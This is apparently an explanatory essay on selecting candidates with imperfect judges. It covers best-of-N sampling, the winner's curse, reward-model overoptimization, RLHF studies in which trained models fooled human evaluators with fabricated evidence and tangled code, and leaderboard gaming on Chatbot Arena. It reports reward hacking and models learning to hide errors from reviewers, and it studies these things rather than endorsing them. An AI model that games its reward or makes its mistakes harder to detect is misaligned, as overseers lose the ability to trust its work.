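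The actual attempts gave similar results. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. But for some model families, the share of wrong solutions rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best number was much higher when the penalty for errors was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, which could easily solve most of the tasks. The exact numbers are therefore out of date, but the argument still applies to tasks that are hard for current models and have imperfect tests.

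Human experts found the same pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model attempted each problem up to eight times, and a program accepted any answer whose final result matched the official one. Three mathematics PhDs then read 100 accepted answers from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from.

| Attempts needed to get both an accepted and a rejected answer | Accepted answers that the PhDs judged wrong |
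|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

The difference between the first two groups could be chance, but the difference between the first and the last is too large for that. The program checked only the final result, so an answer could pass with broken reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also checked answers by hand. They found that right results with flawed reasoning were more common on harder problem sets, and that more attempts didn't eliminate them.

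Rao and colleagues also tested what happens when the check is wrong. For a fifth of the problems, they replaced the official answer with 0. A model given two attempts per problem matched the false answer in 4.3% of cases, and one given 16 attempts matched it in 28.1%. The researchers were collecting accepted answers to train the model on, so these answers would have taught it to repeat its mistakes.

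### Wrong answers from weak and strong models

Stroebl and colleagues found that answers that pass the tests are wrong more often when they come from a weak model than from a strong one. Iyengar measured how often wrong answers pass and found that the rate is higher for strong models. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

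Iyengar calls this a replication of the earlier finding, but one paper measured the share of passing answers that are wrong, and the other measured the share of wrong answers that pass. The numbers in the table are invented, and assume 1,000 answers from each model and tests that accept every correct answer.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 100 |
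| Wrong answers that pass | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 15% | 3% |

The strong model's wrong answers are 15 times as likely to pass as the weak model's, but it produces so few of them that its passing answers are still much more reliable. Its wrong answers probably pass more often because a strong model tends to fail on some unusual case that the tests don't cover, whereas a weak model's program often doesn't work at all.

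The false acceptance rate therefore depends on which model produced the candidates as well as on the judge. Someone who measured a 2% rate on the weak model's answers and then switched to the strong model would expect 2 wrong answers to pass, but 30 would. Iyengar recommends measuring the rate again whenever the model changes.

Adjusting the pass mark can help with judges that give a score, but a test suite that only passes or fails a program has no mark to adjust. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from a larger model more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which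 is about what chance would give.

### When more judges help

A majority vote among several judges can also lower the false acceptance rate. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each member is right more than half the time and the members make their mistakes independently. If three independent judges each accept 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, the majority accepts 97% of good candidates and 3% of bad ones. In the earlier pile with 2% good candidates, this would raise precision from 16% to 41%.

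Voting helps much less when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose one bad candidate in ten is convincing and fools each judge 80% of the time, while the others fool each judge 2% of the time. A single judge still accepts about 10% of bad candidates. A majority of three accepts 9%, and a majority of a thousand accepts 10%, because it accepts nearly all the convincing candidates and almost none of the others. Requiring all three judges to agree would cut the rate to 5%, but it would also reject 27% of good candidates if the judges' mistakes on those were independent.

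According to Iyengar, voting raises the ceiling on success only if it increases the ratio of the true acceptance rate, *t*, to the false acceptance rate, *f*. Voting lowers the ceiling if *f* grows by a larger factor than *t*.

Both outcomes are possible in practice. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, drawing each verdict at random from a pool of eight language models. The candidates were one model's answers to graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics problems (MATH-500).

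| | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in true acceptance rate | up 7% | up 3% (from 93% to 96%) |
| Change in false acceptance rate | down 25% | up 5% (from 51% to 53%) |
| Change in success with 4 answers per question | +1.2 points | between −0.3 and +0.1 points |
| Change in success with 64 answers per question | +4.8 points | between −0.3 and +0.1 points |

Nine verdicts helped on GPQA, and helped more when there were more answers to choose from. On MATH-500 they were wasted effort, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Asking more judges about such an answer mostly adds votes for it.

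*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates how much judges' shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. For a panel of ten language models the average correlation was about 0.21, which makes the panel worth 3.5 judges even when all ten agree. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than five. The shared errors remained when the judges came from different model families or used different prompts.

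Asking one judge repeatedly is usually even less useful. According to *FUSE* (2026), repetition averages out the randomness in the judge's verdicts but keeps its systematic mistakes, which explains why five verdicts from a strong model typically work no better than one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel's majority vote did worse than its best single model, because the weaker judges shared many errors and outvoted it. To identify the best judge, however, people must first establish the quality of a set of candidate outputs.

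### What carries over to human reviewers

These results are about test suites and language models, but the formula also describes a person who accepts or rejects candidates one at a time. People usually run out of time long before they reach the ceiling. A reviewer with the same error rates as the lenient tests would have to read about 11 fixes to find one to accept. At 24 minutes each, that would take more than four hours, and the accepted fix would be good about half the time. The ceiling is more of a problem when a machine tries hundreds of candidates first and passes one on to a person, who may then check it less carefully because the machine approved it.

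A human reviewer's error rates also change as the attempts go on. If the false acceptance rate rose from 5% to 10%, the ceiling in the example would fall from 49% to 32%, and if it fell to 1%, the ceiling would rise to 83%. It's unclear from the evidence on long runs of review whether the rate is more likely to rise or fall. After rejecting twenty bad fixes in a row, a reviewer may become stricter with all fixes, as people in the cell-image experiment did with cells when most of them were cancerous.

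People also remember earlier attempts. A reviewer who found a flaw in one version of a fix will probably look for it in the next, and one who missed a flaw the first time may well miss it again. Both effects violate the formula's assumption that verdicts are independent, and I know of no basis for assuming that they cancel.

Human reviewers can share mistakes too. In the cell-image research, voting made the students miss more of the rare cancerous cells because most of them made the same mistakes, which is also why voting failed on MATH-500. Reviewers who have all read the same AI assessment probably share even more mistakes.

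The opposite problem arises when a candidate needs only one judge to accept it. If one journal rejects a paper, its author can send it to another. Suppose 20% of papers are good, and each journal accepts 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. If authors try up to five journals and the journals make independent mistakes, nearly every good paper gets published, but so do 41% of the bad ones. The share of published papers that are good falls from 69% with one journal to 38% with five. In this case, shared mistakes let fewer bad papers through, because a bad paper rejected by one journal will probably be rejected by the next. Authors could always resubmit, but rewriting a paper for each new journal used to take time, and AI can now do much of that work.

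## Choosing the highest scorer from many candidates

When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, a producer can make all the candidates first and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. An author who tries one journal after another, by contrast, stops at the first acceptance. Extra attempts eventually stop helping with a pass-or-fail check, but with best-of-*N* they can make the result worse, although most tests on real candidates have not found this.

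### The winner's curse

Suppose a judge scores 100 candidates whose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the candidate's quality plus an independent error that follows the same curve. On average, the highest score will be about 3.5, but the candidate that got it will have a quality of only about 1.8. A perfect judge would have picked one with a quality of about 2.5.

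The top scorer is usually both good and lucky. Quality and error vary equally in this example, so on average half of a high score is quality and the other half is error. More generally, if both follow bell curves and average zero,

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to describe the simplest way that selecting by an imperfect score can pick a candidate that is worse than its score suggested. Economists call this the *winner's curse*.

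The winner's curse involves two losses, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes for randomized experiments. The score overstates the winner's quality by about 1.8, and the winner is about 0.7 worse than the best candidate. Halving every score would remove the overstatement without changing which candidate wins. The judge can reduce the second loss only by picking better candidates.

Correcting the scores can change the ranking if the judge examined some candidates more carefully than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 after a quick look with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 after a careful review with an error variance of 1. The formula gives an expected quality of 0.75 for the first and 1 for the second, so the lower scorer is the better choice.

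The overstatement can also make a harmful candidate look useful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a proposed change that makes a system worse by one unit, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also one unit. The change appears to be an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too high by 1.53 units on average, so the change appears to improve the system by about half a unit.

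### Sharing out a fixed amount of review time

In the example with 100 candidates, the judge examines each one as carefully as if there were only five, which a person with a fixed number of hours can't do. Suppose instead that the judge divides the time equally among *N* candidates, and that each score is in effect the average of many short, independent looks. The variance of the error is then inversely proportional to the time each candidate gets, and so proportional to *N*. We assume it is *N*/10, so that error and quality have the same variance when there are ten candidates.

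Write *m* for the average highest value among *N* draws from a standard bell curve. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *N*/10), so the top score averages *m* × √(1 + *N*/10). The formula above divides this by 1 + *N*/10 to get the winner's true quality:

expected quality = *m* / √(1 + *N*/10).

The table compares this reviewer with a perfect judge, and with a judge who always has as much time per candidate as this reviewer has when there are ten candidates.

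| Candidates | Perfect judge | Same time for each candidate | Fixed total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.76 |

When a reviewer has a fixed total time to divide among candidates, adding candidates improves the final pick at first and then makes it worse. The best of 100 candidates is only about twice as far above average as the best of five, but the error variance of each score is 20 times as large because each candidate gets a twentieth of the time. The quality of the pick peaks at about 13 candidates, so a reviewer who receives 100 would do better to discard 87 at random, unread, and divide the time among the rest.

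Without more review time, extra candidates can't raise the best achievable quality above 1.10. Doubling the review time would raise it to 1.32, with about 19 candidates.

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and the shape of the result depends on how errors shrink with review time. If a reviewer needs twenty minutes to understand a code change, spending five minutes on each of four changes may be useless, and adding candidates starts to worsen the result sooner. If part of the error is a blind spot that more time can't remove, the peak is lower but comes at a larger number of candidates. Skimming every candidate and then reading a shortlist properly should work better than dividing the time equally.

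### A judge that fails only at the top

A reward model scores the thousandth candidate the same way it scores the first. Gao and colleagues pointed out that if its errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on quality, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Extra candidates then never lower the expected quality of the one chosen. Best-of-*N* with an unchanged reward model can therefore become harmful only if something is wrong with the model's highest scores.

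Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from an equation that shows why. Rank everything a producer might make by its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of candidates at rank *u*, and *V*(*N*) the expected quality of the top scorer among *N*. Then

*V*(*N*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *N u*^(*N*−1) d*u*.

The winner's expected quality is a weighted average of the quality at every rank, and the weights shift towards the top as *N* grows. A candidate at rank *u* wins only if the other *N* − 1 candidates all rank lower, which has probability *u*^(*N*−1). Any of the *N* candidates could be the winner, so the weight on rank *u* is *N* × *u*^(*N*−1). With one candidate, every rank has the same weight, but with 64, the winner comes from the top 1% almost half the time.

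Suppose a judge ranks many candidates, and 20% of those in the bottom half are good. In the top half, 60% are good, except among the top 1% of all candidates, where only 10% are, perhaps because those candidates contain something the judge badly overrates.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 64 | 36% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 500 | 10% |

Choosing the highest scorer from six candidates gives much better results than taking a single candidate, but choosing from 64 gives worse results. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the fault. Given a random good candidate and a random bad one, this judge scores the good one higher 70% of the time, counting ties as half. If 60% of the top-scoring 1% were good too, the figure would be 71%.

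Gui and colleagues prove that *V*(*N*) can't change direction more often than *Q*(*u*) does. If quality rises all the way up the ranking, adding candidates never makes the best-of-*N* result worse. If quality rises and then falls, the result either rises and then falls as candidates are added, or falls from the start.

### What an extreme score reveals

Whether quality falls among the highest scorers depends on how common very large scoring errors are. Suppose half the candidates are good, with a quality of 1, and the rest are bad, with a quality of 0. A score of 10 could belong to a good candidate with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is than the bad one for three common distributions of error, each with a scale of 1.

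| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Student's *t* (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | more than 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If scoring errors follow a bell curve, which is *light-tailed*, large errors are so rare that an extreme score almost certainly belongs to a good candidate. Best-of-*N* then keeps improving slowly towards the highest possible quality as *N* grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, an extreme score is never more than 2.7 times as likely to come from a good candidate as from a bad one. Best-of-*N* therefore levels off at picking a good candidate 73% of the time.

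When scoring errors follow Student's *t* distribution, which is heavy-tailed, errors of 100 are rare but almost as common as errors of 99. An extreme score therefore provides almost no information about quality, and with enough candidates, choosing the top scorer is no better than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates in this example is 11.

Rare but large scoring errors can make the winner worse as the number of candidates grows. If a scoring program has a rare fault that produces absurdly high scores regardless of quality, the winner will eventually be a candidate that triggered the fault. A fault that affects one candidate in 10,000 hardly matters with 100 candidates but usually determines the winner with 50,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no test with a limited number of candidates can rule out a fall in the winner's quality when more are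 added.

With a more accurate judge, it takes more candidates before the quality of the top scorer starts to fall, but it still falls. In one set of simulations with heavy-tailed errors, the best number of candidates rose from 12 to 32 as the correlation between score and quality rose from 0.5 to 0.95.

Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-*N* worse than a random choice if the judge makes larger errors on bad candidates than on good ones. Bad candidates then get the highest scores as well as the lowest. In another of Gui and colleagues' simulations, such a judge ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time. Its choices were best with 32 candidates, and with 512 their quality was 0.6 standard deviations lower.

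### When wrong answers overtake right ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a formula for roughly when this happens. It treats best-of-*N* as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more.

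The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve is roughly the mean plus √(2 log *n*) standard deviations, where log is the natural logarithm. With few candidates, right answers usually win because of their higher mean. As *n* grows, the top wrong score rises faster, and it catches up when

mean gap = spread gap × √(2 log *n*).

Solving for *n* gives

turnover = exp(mean gap² / (2 × spread gap²)).

| Mean gap | Spread gap | Turnover |
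|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 7 candidates |
| 1 | 0.3 | about 260 |
| 1 | 0.2 | about 270,000 |

A small change in the spread gap therefore determines whether a judge fails after a few candidates or only after more than anyone will ever generate. The formula gives only a rough scale for the best number of candidates. It also ignores how common right answers are, and its approximation is poor for small *n*, so a turnover of 7 just means "very soon".

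If a judge's scores for right answers have a higher mean and a wider spread than its scores for wrong answers, adding candidates always helps. If they have a lower mean but a wider spread, accuracy falls at first and recovers as more candidates are added, so someone who tested only a few candidates would wrongly conclude that adding more only hurts.

### The first large experiments

When selecting harder for a score makes the true result worse, researchers call it *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues first measured this carefully in 2022. Because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, used the smaller models to choose among answers, and checked the choices against the large model.

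True quality first rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. The results followed the law

gain in quality = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *α* reflects how much selection helps at first, and *β* reflects how quickly it goes wrong. The researchers proposed the law after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

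Under this law, quality falls slowly after its peak because *d* grows very slowly with the number of answers. It is 1.2 with 10 answers, 2.4 with 1,000 and 3.2 with 60,000. If quality peaked at 1,000 answers, the law implies that going on to 60,000 would lose only about 9% of the gain. Losing all of it would take about 50 billion answers.

The fall was smaller for larger reward models and for ones with more training data. Gao and colleagues thought most of the fall came from reward models misjudging answers unlike those in their training data. For example, a model might learn that longer answers are better and then favor answers so long that the extra length doesn't help.

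The experiment can't show what happens when people's ratings are themselves mistaken, because the large model was right by definition.

### How much judgment the scores contain

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data but found no clear scaling law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They also used a large reward model as the source of truth, and used it to label the better answer in up to 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

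In theory, the largest gain from a reward model, across all numbers of answers, grows with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, would then raise that gain by only about 41%. This prediction closely fitted the recorded gains, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

The theory also puts an upper limit on what selection can achieve with a given number of comparisons, however many answers the producer generates and however cleverly anyone uses the comparisons. Once the comparisons are the limiting factor, only more judgment helps, as with the reviewer whose time was fixed.

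The proof assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about the quality of answers that weren't compared. That is too pessimistic, since reward models are built to judge those other answers. The close fit suggests that the law may hold anyway. But a machine made the comparisons, and applying the result to human judgment is an inference that Aouad and colleagues leave for later work.

### How often best-of-N has turned harmful

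Gui and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that such failures are uncommon. They used public data in which four language models had each answered questions in five areas: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and short Python programs. Thirteen reward models had scored 32 answers to each question, giving 65 combinations of reward model and area.

Answers with scores in the top eighth were worse than average in only six of the 65, all in programming. The table shows how much accuracy each of these reward models lost when choosing from 32 answers, compared with the number of answers at which it was most accurate.

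| Reward model | Right answer ranked above wrong one | Best number of answers | Accuracy lost by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus clearly showed the rise and fall that the theory describes. The apparent rise for Skywork-Llama could be chance. With the other four, picking the top scorer from two or more answers gave worse results than taking a single answer. None of the six was much better than chance at telling right programs from wrong ones, which an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed. These data showed no example of the more worrying kind of judge, which is accurate overall but fails among the highest-scoring answers. However, with only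 32 answers per question, a fault confined to the top 1% would have been hard to see.

The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and describe what it does. They were less likely to include examples or tests. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that the reward models gave wrong programs high scores because they were tidily presented.

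The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top choices were better than average among programs by Llama 3 8B but worse than average among those by Claude 3 Haiku. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rate may differ for current models.

Gui and colleagues also deliberately caused a failure by hiding the question from reward models. The models scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, sometimes without the question. For one model, Tulu-3 8B, this lowered the number of answers at which accuracy peaked from 64 to 4, and accuracy then fell 6 points as the number rose to 256.

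Much of the failure probably came from a change in format rather than from the missing question. In the original test, the researchers had presented the answer as if a user had written it. When they kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", accuracy peaked at 96 answers and showed no clear fall.

### Why a common warning sign rarely led to failure

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a wider spread of scores. Under that condition, choosing the highest scorer would eventually become less accurate as the number of candidates grew.

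Yet accuracy across all the problems kept rising. With one reward model, Skywork's 8B model based on Qwen3, it rose from 33% with 32 candidate answers to 39% with 8,192. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%, but Yano and colleagues selected those problems because accuracy fell on them.

One explanation is that the turnover often comes at far more answers than people use. Putting this reward model's average figures into the formula gives a turnover in the tens of thousands for Llama 3's answers to competition mathematics problems, but only a little over a hundred for its answers to easier school problems. These estimates are crude because the averages hide large differences between problems.

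Another explanation is the shape of the score distributions. For most of the reward models, the scores of Llama 3's wrong answers stretched further down than up. A wide spread then comes mostly from answers with very low scores, which are never selected. The formula assumes symmetrical bell curves, so it overstates the risk of selecting a wrong answer.

### Robots with a flawed simulator

A harmful outcome can be rare and still serious. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulated environment, the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences at a time, and a separate simulator predicted the outcome of each and chose the best. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the predictions.

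| Across 60 tasks | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No choice (1 candidate) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed judge | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect judge | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Even the flawed judge helped on average, achieving about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. On some tasks, adding candidates clearly made results worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers picked this task because it was one of the clearest failures, and each figure comes from only ten runs.

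A stricter rule, tried on a subset of the tasks, discarded every movement that the flawed judge predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe movements chosen still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, the judge wrongly predicts more dangerous movements to be safe, and no rule based on its predictions can remove them.

### Deciding when to stop

If someone can establish the true quality of a sample of candidates, the simplest rule is to measure where extra candidates stop helping. Gui and colleagues tested this on the public data. On half of the questions, they checked whether the top eighth of answers was worse than average and, if it was, chose a limit on the number of answers. On the other half, the limits raised accuracy in the six failing combinations by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 answers. Across all 65 combinations, the gain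 was less than 1 point because most needed no limit.

This rule is safe only within the range tested. If accuracy is still rising at 32 answers, it could still fall before 1,000. The limit also has to be measured again for a new producer, as the results for Eurus show.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop generating answers that doesn't require knowing which ones are right. After at least 32 answers, a program fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the higher one represents right answers. If the lower curve is wider, the program calculates the turnover and stops once it has generated that many answers. With a budget of 8,192 answers, the rule saved 21–32% of the work for four reward models and changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point. The assumption fails when wrong answers score higher on average, but stopping early could do harm in only about 1.4% of cases.

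Another approach is to generate just as many candidates but rely less on the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes choosing at random among candidates that score above a threshold, and proves that the guaranteed result doesn't get worse as *N* grows. For the earlier judge that failed in its top 1%, a random choice from the top tenth would be good 55% of the time, compared with 28% for the top scorer among 100. If a judge's top scores are reliable, this rule would somewhat lower the quality of the candidates chosen.

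Khattar and colleagues tried a similar method that chose movements at random, favoring those with higher scores. The best setting raised safe completion by about 4 points for two of the three kinds of simulator error and made little difference for the third. No single setting was best in every case.

A judge can also be more cautious with scores it has less reason to trust. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic form of scoring. It also cites earlier evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, which is to be expected if the models share some of their mistakes.

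## When candidates are selected for human approval

Most of the judges in the last section were reward models, which stand in for people, but people have blind spots too. A person may approve a candidate because it is good or because they don't notice what is wrong with it. Selecting for approval therefore removes the faults people see and keeps the ones they miss, even if neither the model nor its developers intend to deceive anyone.

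### Picking answers and training on approval

Suppose a model writes 100 answers. Forty are correct, 40 contain an obvious error and 20 contain a hidden one. A judge who rejects only the obvious errors accepts 60 answers, of which 40 are correct. Selection has raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 67%, but the judge can't see any of the remaining errors.

Training on human approval goes further than picking among existing answers because it changes what the model writes next. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's ratings of a model's answers, then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. The adjusted model could win more approval by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice.

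| | Correct | Obvious error | Hidden error | Approved | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| Training makes answers more accurate | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Training makes errors harder to see | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

The judge approves all 100 answers in both trained cases, so the approval rate can't be used to tell them apart. In the last row, the false acceptance rate has risen from 33% to 100%, although the judge is exactly as careful as before. The likelier outcome depends on whether the model can learn to do the task. If it can, giving correct answers is a reliable way to get approval; otherwise, training can only improve how the answers are presented.

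*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes the problem mathematically when people see only part of what a model does. Training then favors whatever looks best to them. If the result is worse than it could have been, the model must be giving people an inflated impression of its work, or making its good work more visible in ways that make the work itself worse, or both.

### Forty-five people checking answers and code

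Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs for difficult exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the exercise's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

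For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. These evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct verdicts. They didn't tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

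The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a specialized reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general one built from votes on chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings to build a reward model for programming. Because they had noticed that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program, they rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two easiest tests.

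| | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False acceptance rate, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The evaluators in the first row got 58.5% of their verdicts wrong, which is worse than random guessing. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from harder questions. It doesn't seem to come from laziness either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

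The trained reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced more tangled code, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the exercise's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

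When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The programming result is less certain than the other because, with only ten evaluators, the increase in wrong verdicts barely reached statistical significance.

### What the model could not read

The models in this experiment had about seven billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code, which had cut the passages very short during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the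 passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the training couldn't reward it for doing so.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model and gave the full passages to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also used a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, much as in the second row of the first table. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

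They didn't repeat the human study, so it is unclear how convincing people would find the repaired model's errors. The model could be right more often and still be more misleading when it is wrong. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. Training in that experiment had cut off about a third of the exercise descriptions, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the effect.

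In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. This is a fair model of an overloaded reviewer, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard training and didn't mention withholding the passage. Its results are good evidence that people find errors more convincing when training can't reward accuracy, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

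Two studies from 2025 found related patterns without repeating the experiment. In *Machine Bullshit*, RLHF increased the share of answers that got a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate. However, the researchers had trained some of those models specifically to persuade, which is a different goal from winning approval for correct answers.

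### Choosing a chatbot by popular vote

Human judges also do best-of-*N* selection on a large scale. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model at once and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested at least 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with models on the leaderboard.

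The researchers also simulated how much a company could gain this way, but the paper gives two different answers. Its summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text puts it at about 50 points from twenty. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the highest of twenty averages 1.87. The first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena, which runs the site, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena is right, so the simulation can't show how much a company would gain on the real site.

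A small test on the site gives a better idea of how much is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Both sides are right, because a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting that noise. Margins of about 21 points suggest a typical error of about 11. With errors of that size, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the highest score would gain about 22 points on average without improving the model.

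This is the winner's curse, and it fades if the site keeps collecting votes after release. Arena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

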